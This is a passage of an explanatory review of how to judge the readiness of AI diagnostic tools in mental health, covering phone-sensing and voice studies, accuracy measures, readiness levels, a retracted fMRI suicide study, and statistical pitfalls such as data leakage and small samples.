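# From proof of concept to validated system: judging the readiness of AI diagnostic tools in mental health

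## What the tools infer, and what separates a demonstration from a validated system

AI diagnostic tools in mental health are programs that estimate a person's psychiatric state from data such as a phone's location log, a voice recording or a brain scan. Some are designed to detect a condition such as depression, others to grade its severity or warn of a relapse. Psychiatric diagnosis depends mostly on what patients report and how a clinician interprets it. Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Psychiatry in the age of AI*, name the lack of objective markers as one cause of misdiagnosis and late treatment.

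Many of the tools rely on passive sensing, which collects data from a phone or wearable without the person having to do anything. Huckvale, Venkatesh and Christensen (2019), in *Toward clinical digital phenotyping*, counted more than 80 papers since 2015 on psychiatric uses of data from personal devices. They saw an emerging template in which researchers compute features from phone data, then look for a relationship with a questionnaire score. Such a study can show that an inference is possible, but other evidence is needed to decide whether a clinician should act on the result for a particular patient.

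### From signal to diagnosis

Nearly every tool has the same four parts. The first is a raw signal, such as location fixes, heartbeats, keystroke timing, sound or an MRI image. Software reduces the signal to features, which are numbers that summarise it. A model, which is a formula whose settings a computer has tuned on past examples, then turns the features into an estimate. The fourth part is the label attached to each past example, which is the answer the model was trained to reproduce and came from a questionnaire or an interview.

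In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) used data from 650 Android users across the United States. An app on a hypothetical participant's phone records its GPS location every five minutes and logs each time she unlocks the screen. After 14 days, the app has up to 4,032 location records, but nobody could tell her mood by looking at them.

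Methods for turning location fixes into features draw heavily on Saeb, Zhang and colleagues (2015), *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior*. Their software estimated speed and excluded every fix where the person was moving faster than 1 km/h. It then grouped the remaining fixes into places with a radius of at most 500 metres. It defined home as the place where the person spent the most time between midnight and 6 a.m., a rule that would misidentify a night nurse's home.

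Suppose our participant spent 80% of her stationary time at home and 20% at work. One feature, entropy, measures how evenly she divided her time. It is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of time at each place. Hers is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2), or about 0.50. An even split would give 0.69, the maximum for two places. Dividing by that maximum gives normalised entropy, which is 0.72 for her and 1 for an even split. Saeb and colleagues found that people with lower normalised entropy tended to report more depressive symptoms. Another feature, circadian movement, measures how closely her travels repeat on a 24-hour cycle. Her screen unlocks yield further features, including her average phone use in each six-hour block of the day and an estimate of when she fell asleep, bringing the total for the fortnight to a few dozen figures.

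The 2026 review *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes* distinguishes low-level features, such as a step count, from behavioural markers, such as social withdrawal, which researchers infer from combinations of features. These inferences are easy to get wrong. A woman who spends 80% of her time at home may be withdrawing from her friends, or she may have a new baby.

The software then fills gaps in her data with estimates and puts all the features on a common scale for the model. The model that performed best for Adler and colleagues was a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. Combining the trees' outputs gives a risk between 0 and 1. If her risk is 0.62 and the developers have set the threshold at 0.5, the tool flags her.

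Other signals go through the same stages. In a voice recording, the features might be speech rate and flatness of intonation, both of which Zheng and Zhang link to depression and anxiety. In an MRI study, they might be how strongly brain regions are connected.

### Where the label comes from

What the risk of 0.62 means depends on the label. Adler and colleagues took their labels from the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts. On the PHQ-9, people report how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27, and 10 or more is the usual cut-off. If our participant scores 12, her label in the training data is "depressed".

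No clinician has diagnosed her, though. The stronger reference standard, the measure against which researchers judge a tool, is a structured clinical interview, in which a trained clinician works through fixed questions to reach a diagnosis. These interviews vary, as Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018) explain in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*. In semi-structured interviews, the clinician may add questions and judge whether a symptom is present. In fully structured interviews, lay interviewers read a script word for word, which may make the interviews more consistent but less valid.

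### Measuring accuracy

Researchers have tested the PHQ-9 itself against interviews, so it can illustrate the measures of accuracy. The table gives counts calculated from the percentages in *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression*, a study of primary care patients in Botswana that used a short structured interview called the MINI as its reference standard.

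| | Depression at interview | No depression at interview | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 72 | 31 | 103 |
| PHQ-9 below 10 | 33 | 121 | 154 |
| Total | 105 | 152 | 257 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 72 of 105, or 69%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears, here 121 of 152, or 80%. Both are calculated from the table's columns. A patient with a positive result needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. The top row shows that 72 of the 103 people above the cut-off had depression, or 70%. This figure would be lower in a group where depression was rarer. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who don't have the condition, here 121 of 154, or 79%.

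Balanced accuracy, here 74%, is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It keeps a tool from scoring well just by giving everyone the most common result. If one person in ten is depressed, a tool that labels everyone as not depressed is right 90% of the time, but its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

All these figures apply to a single cut-off. Lowering it to 5 raises sensitivity in the Botswana sample to 93% but reduces specificity to 47%. The AUC summarizes performance over every possible cut-off. It is the probability that the tool ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Adler and colleagues got a median of 0.55. A tool with a good AUC can still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks don't match the rates that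 then occur. For example, it could rank everyone correctly but give each person twice their true risk.

A phone model can inherit errors from the label it is trained to predict. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a pooled analysis in which the PHQ-9, at a cut-off of 10, had a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% against semi-structured interviews. A phone model that reproduced the questionnaire perfectly would therefore miss 15 of every 100 people with major depression and flag 15 of every 100 without it. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* quotes lower sensitivities for the questionnaire, 67% to 75%, against fully structured interviews. An accuracy figure for a phone model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these measures the model had to match.

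### Detecting, grading and forecasting

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen later. Psychiatric tools also try to estimate severity. A tool that succeeds at one of these tasks will not necessarily succeed at the others.

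To show that a tool detects a current disorder, researchers have to compare its output with a diagnosis that covers the same period. The phone studies differ on this. Adler and colleagues used phone data from the two weeks up to and including the questionnaire, the same period the questions ask about. Saeb and colleagues gave out the PHQ-9 at the start of the two weeks, so their phone data describe what people did after reporting their symptoms. That timing is reasonable for finding correlates of depression, but less suited to supporting a claim of detection.

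A tool that estimates severity should be judged by how closely its scores match the questionnaire's, in points. Saeb and colleagues estimated PHQ-9 scores with a typical error of about 4 points, or 23.5% of the observed range of 0 to 17. The scale's severity bands are 5 points wide, so an error of that size can easily put someone in the wrong band. A tool meant to follow a patient over time must also detect change within that person, as well as differences between people. Adler and colleagues found that models personalised to each participant reached an AUC of 0.68, while repeating each person's first questionnaire score for every later date scored above 0.80.

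To test whether a tool can forecast relapse, researchers need patients who are well at the start, data from before any relapse, and enough relapses to measure the tool's accuracy. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group for an external test. If a fifth of patients relapse within a year, observing 100 relapses requires following 500 patients for that year. Two weeks of data from people who are already depressed cannot replace such a study, however accurate the model is.

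Strong predictors can also be of little use in clinical decisions. In *Beyond Step Count*, Ortiz and Mulsant (2024) give the example of an older man with depression and heavy drinking, whose risk of suicide over the next year may be 100 times that of the general population. His absolute risk is still about 1%, and psychiatrists cannot admit 100 such patients for a year to prevent one suicide.

### Technology readiness levels

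Engineers had to judge partly proven technology long before psychiatrists did. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the agency's researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-step scale of maturity in 1974, and NASA moved to nine steps in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) describes the nine steps with examples, and the table condenses that account.

| Level | Stage | Example from Mankins |
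|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observation of basic principles | Strength of a new fibre at different temperatures |
| 2 | Formulation of a concept or application | Possible uses of a new superconductor |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Hydrogen propellant reaching the required state in a laboratory |
| 4 | Validation of components in a laboratory | Avionics algorithm on a bench with simulated inputs |
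| 5 | Validation of components in a relevant environment | Solar array in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
| 6 | Demonstration of a prototype in a relevant environment | Small working radiator on a Space Shuttle flight |
| 7 | Demonstration of a near-full-scale prototype in space | Mars Pathfinder rover |
| 8 | Completion and qualification of the actual system | New control algorithm aboard the Hubble telescope |
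| 9 | Successful use of the actual system on missions | New AI tool in operational mission control |

Level 3 concerns whether the one thing the whole idea depends on is possible. For a phone tool, that thing is a usable link between everyday behaviour and depression. The 2015 study by Saeb and colleagues is a good example. With location data from 18 people, a model using normalised entropy alone separated those scoring 5 or more on the PHQ-9 from the rest with 86.5% accuracy. The result justified more research, but the sample was small and the threshold was half the usual cut-off.

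Levels 5 and 6 require testing in a "relevant environment". At level 5 engineers test components with realistic supporting equipment, and at level 6 they test a representative prototype of the system. The relevant environment depends on the application, as NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its engineering handbook, points out. Mankins's radiator had to be tested in space because whether it worked depended on the combined effects of weightlessness, vacuum and temperature, and no laboratory could reproduce all three. For a depression tool, the relevant environment is presumably ordinary life, with patients using their own phones, which sometimes run out of battery. The patients should also be as varied as those who come to a clinic. Some of them will be grieving, anxious or physically ill, and a study that only compares depressed volunteers with healthy ones doesn't test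 the tool on such people.

Level 9 means that the actual system has worked in real operations and that engineers have fixed the last bugs. The rating applies only to that system in that use. If the design and the environment change, NASA drops a proven technology to level 5, at least initially. NASA also rates a system only as high as its least mature part. GPS has guided drivers for decades, but a depression tool uses it for a new purpose, and the tool can rate no higher than the model that interprets the location data.

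Others have since adapted the scale to health care and machine learning. It needs some adapting because a rocket's failure is obvious, while a depression tool that misses one patient in three could run for years without anyone noticing, since nobody routinely interviews the people it clears. Being in use is therefore weaker evidence that a diagnostic tool works than that a spacecraft does, and someone has to check the tool's results against a reference standard.

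### What "validated" adds

Researchers call that checking validation. Collins and colleagues complain that the term is ill defined and that readers wrongly take "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use, when it may mean only that somebody ran a study with "validation" in the title, possibly with poor results. The term also covers two different kinds of test. Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the study that produced it, while external validation tests the unchanged model on people from another place, time or study.

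Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients differ between places, measurements differ between instruments, and both change over the years. They cite a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched the fracture and non-fracture images on patient characteristics and hospital details such as the scanner model, its AUC fell to 0.52. They also cite EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% over a decade while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, even though it ranked patients about as well as before.

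Their argument rules out calling a model valid without qualification. It still allows the narrower claim a clinic needs, that a tool performs as stated for specified people, devices and settings. In that sense, a validated system is a fixed tool with evidence across the whole range of uses its makers claim for it. A proof of concept makes no such claim, so one sample tested under favourable conditions is enough.

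Keeping the tool fixed matters as much as the range. Adler and colleagues trained on 520 people, tested on the other 130, rotated the groups until everyone had been in a test set, and repeated this 100 times with new groupings. This produced 500 random forests, and the AUC of 0.55 describes the procedure used to train them, which is a sensible way to study that procedure. A clinic, however, would install one forest, with one threshold and one way of filling gaps in the data. An accuracy figure applies to that tool only if the developers change none of these between testing and clinical use.

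Freezing a tool is in tension with the advice of Van Calster and colleagues to update models regularly, because a frozen tool gradually becomes less accurate, as EuroSCORE did. Treating each update as a new version that needs its own test resolves this. Mankins applied the same rule to launch vehicles. A new engine went back to a lower level on the readiness scale, however many times the vehicle had flown.

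## Feasibility studies: what small samples have shown, and how few were followed up

Evidence for level 3 on the readiness scale usually comes from a feasibility study, a small study that tests whether researchers can collect the data, whether people will tolerate the process, and whether the data contain a usable signal. Such studies are worth doing before anyone pays for a large trial, because they can show whether phones record what the tool needs. Many also report an accuracy figure, which is much harder to trust than the findings on feasibility.

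### Phone location and depression

The 2015 study by Saeb and colleagues recruited 40 adults through the classified-ads site Craigslist. Each carried a phone with the team's app for two weeks, and staff phoned and emailed to check that it was working. All 40 finished, but only 28 supplied enough data for any analysis, and only 18 supplied enough location data. Some participants hadn't charged their phones, some went long periods without a network connection, and an early version of the app had trouble reaching the server. These losses are a useful finding because patients in an ordinary clinic would probably get less technical help than these volunteers did.

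Nine of the 18 scored 5 or more on the PHQ-9. The team tested ten features, eight from location and two from phone use, and six of them correlated significantly with PHQ-9 scores. The strongest correlation, for circadian movement, was −0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Saeb and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't corrected for testing so many features. Chance produces about one significant correlation in 20 tests, so six out of ten is hard to attribute to chance, although several of the features measure nearly the same thing and tend to reach or miss significance together.

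The 86.5% accuracy of normalised entropy is less reliable because the team tested eight location features separately and this was the best of them. Circadian movement was 78.6% accurate, and the number of places a person visited was 41.5% accurate, which is worse than tossing a coin. Some of normalised entropy's lead is probably luck. A model that combined all eight features was 78.8% accurate, which is probably the fairer figure, though it is still based on 18 people.

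The group then looked for the same correlations in ten weeks of data from 48 college students, and reported the results in *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity* (Saeb, Lattie and colleagues, 2016). The data came from StudentLife, a 2014 project that used smartphones to study students' mental health and academic performance. The students had filled in the PHQ-9 at the start and the end. Location variance, entropy and circadian movement again correlated with depression scores, but less strongly, at −0.43 to −0.46. Squaring these correlations shows that each feature accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the students' scores, compared with between a third and two-fifths in the 2015 sample.

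The link between how people move around and how depressed they say they are appeared again in the students' data, though it was weaker. This is good evidence that the link is real, but it doesn't show whether the 2015 classifier works. Testing that would mean running the classifier unchanged on the students' data.

A 2015 comparison found that people with depressive symptoms spent more of their time at home than people without them. *Differential temporal utility of passively sensed smartphone features for depression and anxiety* (2024) followed participants over time and separated two effects that the earlier comparison could not. When people spent more time at home than was usual for them, their later PHQ-8 scores tended to be higher, but people who generally stayed at home more than others did not have reliably higher scores. If this holds up, time at home could help a tool monitor a patient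 whose habits it has already recorded, but it would be of little use for screening someone new.

### Brain scans and suicidal thoughts

In 2017, Marcel Just of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that a model could use brain scans to identify young adults with suicidal thoughts. They scanned participants with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain, while the participants thought about words such as "death", "trouble" and "carefree". To test the model, they trained it on all the participants but one, had it classify the one they had left out, and repeated this for each participant. It correctly classified 15 of 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 16 of 17 controls, an accuracy of 91%.

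The paper helped two of its authors win a five-year, $3.8 million grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health for a larger study, according to *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* (2023), an investigation by Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn research. Other papers had cited the paper 134 times before the team retracted it.

Much of the early criticism concerned the sample. The team scanned 79 people and used 34 in the main analysis. It excluded the others because their brain responses to the words were not distinct enough, which the team attributed to noisy scans. A clinic could hardly turn patients away for that reason. The team later ran the model on 21 of the excluded people, all of whom had suicidal thoughts, and it identified 87% of them. Dukart et al. (2021) pointed out that the team did not run it on the 24 excluded controls. The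 extra test therefore measured only sensitivity, and a model that labelled everyone suicidal would have scored 100%.

Before publication, one of the journal's reviewers described the 34 participants as "cherry-picked", and another wanted a replication in a new sample. The editor rejected the manuscript in July 2017 but offered to reconsider it if the team supplied a replication. The journal published the paper that October without one. When criticism resumed in 2019, the journal replied that the work was an "important proof of concept".

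Dukart and his co-authors then tested how fragile the result was, using data and code that Just's team had released. They changed six settings in the analysis one at a time, such as the smallest cluster of brain tissue that the software would accept. In every case the original choice gave the highest accuracy, and even minor changes often lowered it substantially. They also shuffled the labels 800 times to see how much accuracy varied by chance in a sample this small, and put the 95% confidence interval at about 20%. Just's team conceded that the sample was small but defended the work, and said that results from the larger study were coming.

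A second reanalysis was more damaging to the original finding. The final model used only 6 of the 30 words and 5 of roughly 25 brain regions. *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI* (Verstynen and Körding, 2021) concluded that the team had chosen them by searching all participants' data for the combination that best separated the two groups. This is data leakage, which inflates accuracy because information about the people in the test has already shaped the model. Verstynen and Körding reran the test with different words and regions. The table gives their results, with head counts calculated from the percentages.

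| Words and regions in the model | Accuracy | Correct out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| The original 6 words and 5 regions | 91% | 31 |
| The original 6 words, all regions | 65% | 22 |
| All 30 words, the original 5 regions | 59% | 20 |
| All 30 words, all regions | 41% | 14 |
| Words and regions from a new search | 32% | 11 |

Only the version with all the words and all the regions avoids the leak. It classified 14 people correctly, compared with about 17 expected from guessing, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The new search selected only one word, "vitality", which was not among the original six.

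The reanalysis shows that these data don't support the published claim, but it has limits. Just's team had not released all of its code, so Verstynen and Körding had to reconstruct the search, and they used a different kind of classifier. A score of 41% also doesn't prove that brain scans hold no information about suicidal thoughts, because a model given every word and region has far too many features to learn from 33 people.

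Just, Pan and colleagues withdrew the paper in *Retraction Note* (2023), five and a half years after it appeared and almost three years after Verstynen and Körding sent their critique to the journal. In the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduced in *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), they accept the substance of that critique, explaining that the method overestimated accuracy because its features "were tuned to that particular dataset". Just maintained afterwards that the main effect was real and said the group was preparing a corrected paper. Simon Eickhoff, one of Dukart's co-authors, would have preferred to leave the original online beside the critiques.

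The journal had defended the study as a proof of concept, but without the leak the study no longer met even that low standard.

A more recent study, *Neuroimaging and natural language processing-based classification of suicidal thoughts* (2024), compared patients whom a psychiatrist might really need to tell apart. All of them had depression, and some also had suicidal thoughts, whereas Just's controls were healthy. The developers trained their model on 152 patients and tested it on 58 from a hospital in a different area, with consistent results. The model reached an AUC of 0.738 from structural MRI, 0.748 from the psychiatrists' notes, and 0.794 from both together. These results are believable, but the scan on its own did no better than notes that clinicians write anyway, which raises the question of whether it is worth the cost.

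### Words and voices

*Using valence and arousal scoring in speech to detect depressive symptoms* (So, Tsang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of 116 family caregivers in Hong Kong. All came through one community centre, and 114 were women. In interviews recorded in 2018 and 2019, social workers asked each caregiver 12 open questions about family life, none directly about symptoms.

Software transcribed the answers and looked up the words in a dictionary that rates Chinese words from 1 to 9 on valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how much excitement they convey). "Great luck" has a valence of 8.9 and "stroke" has 1.4. The researchers adjusted the ratings for phrases such as "not happy" and "very happy". Their labels came from the Beck Depression Inventory-II, a 21-question self-report scale with a maximum score of 63. They counted a score of 20 or more as high, and 32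 of the caregivers scored in that range.

Caregivers with high scores used slightly less pleasant words on average, but the difference was not significant. The valence of their words did rise and fall less predictably, and they had more bursts of high arousal. However, So and colleagues defined a burst as a word above the 95th percentile of that person's own arousal ratings. About one word in 20 exceeds that threshold by definition, so people who talk more will tend to have more bursts, and the feature may partly measure how long the answers were.

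So and colleagues trained nine types of model on three sets of features and tested them with nested cross-validation, which sets the threshold for flagging people on one part of the data and measures accuracy on another. The model they emphasise had a sensitivity of 72.5%, a specificity of 56.3% and an AUC of 0.70. At those rates, it would catch 23 of the 32 high scorers in this sample and wrongly flag 37 of the other 84 caregivers. About 38% of the people it flagged would have high scores, compared with 28% of the whole group.

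That is a modest gain by the researchers' own weighting, which counts a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. The model missed 9 cases and raised 37 false alarms, for a penalty of 73 points. Flagging all 116 caregivers, without listening to any of them, would give a penalty of 84.

Leakage may be a concern here too. The researchers selected features that differed significantly between the two groups, but they do not specify in the main text whether they repeated the selection inside each training set. If they selected the features only once, using all participants, even 0.70 is somewhat too high. They call the work proof-of-concept evidence, note that no participant received a clinical diagnosis, and state that the method isn't ready for use.

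Other researchers study the sound of the voice. Several have reported that people with depression speak at a lower pitch, which would be very cheap to test. Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment*, found 17 studies of voice acoustics and depression, six of which gave enough figures on pitch to combine. The depressed groups averaged 1.82 Hz lower. Adults typically speak at between 100 and 200 Hz, so this is a difference of one or two per cent, and it was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.56). The result suggests that average pitch is a poor marker of depression, despite the earlier reports. It isn't evidence against machine-learning studies, which combine many features of the voice, because the review left them out.

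### What a small study can settle

These studies are best suited to practical questions, and the answers can be discouraging even when the signal is real. When the fMRI paper came out in 2017, one expert told the Science Media Centre that this kind of scanning was available only at advanced research institutions and required cooperative patients. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to lie still and think about 30 words on request.

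The practical results are better for phones and watches. *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing* (2026) reports on more than 4,000 people who agreed to share iPhone and Apple Watch data for up to 12 months while completing regular questionnaires and interview-based scales. Engagement stayed high over the year, which largely answers the concern that people would give up or let their batteries run down, at least among those who own these devices and volunteer for research. The paper covers recruitment, methods and the course of participants' symptoms, so it is evidence that such data can be collected at scale, but not that they can be used to diagnose depression.

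To learn whether people find a tool acceptable, researchers have to ask them. So and colleagues suggest that questions about family life may feel less intrusive than questions about symptoms, but they did not collect the caregivers' views, and they admit the idea is speculative.

A small study can also show that a signal exists, provided that the researchers isolate it, which is easy to get wrong. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* (2026) describes two weeks of phone data from 95 adults. Clinicians rated their symptoms on the Hamilton scales, which give a better label than a self-report questionnaire. The researchers trained models to predict whether each person's score would rise, fall or stay the same, using the phone data along with the person's age, sex and starting score. Someone who starts with a very high score is more likely to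 drop than to climb, so a model could beat chance without using the phone data. Comparison with a model given only age, sex and starting score tests whether the phone data improves the predictions.

Small studies are weakest as evidence of accuracy. The 2015 location analysis had nine depressed participants, so misclassifying one more of them would have lowered its sensitivity by 11 percentage points. The mix of participants is often artificial too. In both the 2015 and 2017 analyses, half of the participants had the condition, so neither shows what share of a tool's warnings would be false in a practice where one patient in ten has it. No clinician in these studies acted on a model's output, so the studies also don't show whether using the tools would benefit patients.

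### How many models went further

All of this matters more because researchers have mostly not tested promising models on new people. *Methodological and Quality Flaws in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Tornero-Costa, Martinez-Millana and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 129 papers on AI in mental health from 2016 to 2021, which contained 153 analyses.

| Finding | Analyses (of 153) | Share |
|---|---|---|
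| External validation, with or without internal | 21 | 14% |
| Internal validation only | 108 | 71% |
| No validation method reported | 24 | 16% |
| Training sample of 150 people or fewer | 57 | 37% |
| Statistical power of the sample considered | 12 | 8% |
| AI analysis at high risk of bias | 139 | 91% |
| AI analysis at low risk of bias | 5 | 3% |
| AI analysis not assessable | 9 | 6% |

Of the 153 analyses, 152 were designed to develop a new model, one to test an existing model, and none to update one. Researchers in this literature therefore almost never followed up on models that others had developed.

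A high risk of bias means that a study's design or analysis could easily have distorted its results, not that the results are wrong. The reviewers judged this from each study's methods, using a standard checklist called PROBAST. The usual faults were unsuitable preparation of the data, poor handling of missing values, and too little validation to show whether a model fitted only its own sample. The figure of 139 refers to the AI analysis alone. When the reviewers also considered how each study had chosen its participants and defined its predictors and outcomes, they rated just one of the 153 at low risk overall.

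These figures describe AI research in mental health broadly. Only 20 of the analyses aimed at diagnosis, while the largest group, 44, evaluated treatments. The reviewers searched only for clinical trials, which they took to include observational studies, and 62 of the analyses used data from randomised trials. The failure rate for diagnostic tools could therefore be different, but it seems unlikely to be much lower, because data from randomised trials are usually collected more carefully than data from a pilot study with a phone app.

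Other researchers often couldn't have followed up on these studies. Of the 153 analyses, 142 used private data, and only 9 reported the settings or coefficients that another team would need to rebuild the model. Critics found the flaw in the retracted fMRI study because Just's team, to its credit, had shared its data and much of its code. A similar error in most of the 153 analyses would probably still be undiscovered.

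Newer reviews offer little evidence that the problem has gone away. Alhalawany, Khatatbeh and Jawkhab (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Mental Health*, reviewed 88 publications from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that many systems remain experimental, with limited external validation. Their review also covers education and ethics, and it mixes original studies with earlier reviews, so it cannot show whether the 14% has since improved.

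Other fields have moved faster. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 studies from 2025 that applied AI to MRI or CT scans, mostly for tumours, strokes and other conditions relevant to neurosurgery. Of these, 69 (76%) included external validation. The comparison somewhat overstates neurosurgery's lead, because "external validation" was one of the reviewers' search terms, so studies without it were less likely to turn up. Even in this group, only 28 studies reported calibration, and only 17 compared the model with human experts.

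Differences in the available data probably explain part of the gap. Hospitals routinely scan people with tumours and strokes, so a second hospital may already have the images that a validation study needs. To test a psychiatric model, researchers usually have to find new patients, collect phone data or recordings from them, and interview them. Dukart and his co-authors note that these patients are typically hard to recruit, and they want funders and regulators to commit to supporting validation studies.

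## Statistical reasons why accuracy falls outside the original study

A psychiatric model's accuracy often drops when researchers test it on new people. *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry* (Chen, Schultebraucks and Wu, 2026) cites models that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to treatment, but did no better than chance on patients from other clinical trials. Sometimes accuracy drops because there was never a signal. It can also drop because the original researchers split their data badly, had too few participants or chose unusually clear cases. Measured accuracy can fall even when the tool works as well as before. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how large each effect can be.

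### Leakage between training and test data

A phone study usually collects many records from each participant, such as one set of features per day. If the developers shuffle all the records and hold some back for testing, most participants will have records in both the training and the test data. The model can then score well by recognising individual participants rather than signs of their illness.

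*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with four imaginary people who each contribute ten records. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If the developers split the data by record, the model can learn from nine of one person's records that anyone who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy, so it classifies the tenth correctly and its accuracy is 100%. If they split by person, so that nobody appears in both the training and test sets, the model misclassifies the slower healthy person and the faster patient, and its accuracy is about 50%.

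The team then tested both methods on recognising activities from real phone-sensor data, recorded while 30 people sat, stood, lay down, walked and used stairs. Splitting by person gave an error rate of 27% with data from two people, which fell to about 7% with data from all 30. Splitting by record gave about 2% with two people and hardly changed as the researchers added more. Developers should be suspicious of an error rate that doesn't improve with fifteen times as many people. Splitting by record is probably even more misleading in diagnosis. Everyone in this dataset performed every activity, but a person's diagnosis often stays the same throughout a study, so a model can get the diagnosis right just by recognising the person.

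A simulation allowed the team to compare both estimates with the truth. Each simulated measurement was the sum of four parts:

*y* = *aβ* + *bu* + *cv* + *dε*

Here *β* is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, *u* is a random quantity that stays fixed for each person, *v* varies from record to record, and *ε* is a random offset for each feature. The other letters set the size of each term. Raising *b* makes individuals more distinctive without making patients easier to tell from healthy people. When the dataset had few people, raising *b* barely changed the error rate from splitting by record but steeply increased the error rate from splitting by person. When the team tested the trained models on ten new simulated people, the true error was close to the estimate from splitting by person and far higher than the estimate from splitting by record.

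Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes and found that 28 had mistakenly split their data by record, which can put the same person's data in both the training and test sets. Among the 47 studies with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13% for those that split by person. The studies covered different conditions, so the split may not explain the whole gap. Other researchers cited both groups about equally often.

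Splitting by person doesn't remove every false clue, though. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017), a published exchange about the paper, Little, Varoquaux and colleagues disagree about how much this split solves. Little imagines a study whose healthy participants are all younger than its patients. A model that learned to detect age would still pass a test on held-out people from that study. Little also warns that holding out whole people can make a model look worse than it is, because the training data then lack any patterns peculiar to them. That may be true, but a clinic's new patients will also be missing from the training data. Varoquaux recommends testing on new people if the tool is meant to diagnose new patients, and on later measurements if it is meant to follow patients whose earlier data it already has.

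Choosing features using data from all participants, including those later used for testing, can inflate accuracy just as badly. This was the error behind the retracted fMRI study of suicidal thoughts. In a hypothetical study of 30 people, 15 of them depressed, with 1,000 random yes-or-no features, any particular feature has only a 0.26% chance of matching the diagnosis in at least 23 people. But there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will. A developer who picks the best feature first, and then tests it on one held-out person at a time, will usually report an accuracy of 77% or more, even though the feature predicts depression no better than chance.

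### Small samples and selective publication

A study with no leakage can still report high accuracy by chance. Suppose researchers test a useless model on 30 people, half of them depressed, and each answer has a 50% chance of being correct. The probability of exactly *k* correct answers is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 30, divided by 2³⁰. Adding the probabilities for 20 to 30 correct answers gives 4.9%, so about one such study in twenty would report an accuracy of 67% or more. With 100 people, about one in 2,300 would.

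Chance variation in small studies would do little harm if every study were published, but good results are easier to publish than bad ones. If 100 teams each test a useless model, with a true accuracy of 50%, on 30 people, and only those that find an accuracy of 67% or more publish, readers will see about five papers with an average accuracy of 69%.

Selection also exaggerates the accuracy of models that do work. If a model is right 60% of the time, about 29% of 30-person studies will find an accuracy of 67% or more. If only those studies are published, the model's average published accuracy will be 71%. A large follow-up study will then find something close to 60%. The model's true accuracy will have been 60% all along, but readers may conclude that it failed to generalise to new patients.

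The usual way of testing models on small samples makes this harder to spot. Many teams hold out one person at a time, but Varoquaux advises against this because a single person is a poor basis for measuring error. The usual recommendation is to hold out 10% to 20% of the data and repeat the process with many different splits. Repetition makes the result depend less on who is in the test set, but it doesn't add any people. For a model with an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way with 30 people and about 6 with 300, however many times the data are split.

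### Clear cases and clinic patients

Even a large, careful study measures a tool's accuracy only for the kind of people who took part. Accuracy usually falls when the tool moves from clear cases and healthy volunteers to the mixed patients of a clinic. Epidemiologists call this a spectrum effect.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives an idea of how often real patients have more than one disorder. The trials tested diagnoses for the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, by having two clinicians interview each patient separately. The organisers deliberately kept patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms. In Houston, most patients with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), alcohol use disorder or generalised anxiety had more than one of the four. At least one clinician diagnosed major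 depression in 26 of the 43 patients in the PTSD group who had both interviews. A tool for that clinic would have to distinguish patients with PTSD alone from those who also have depression.

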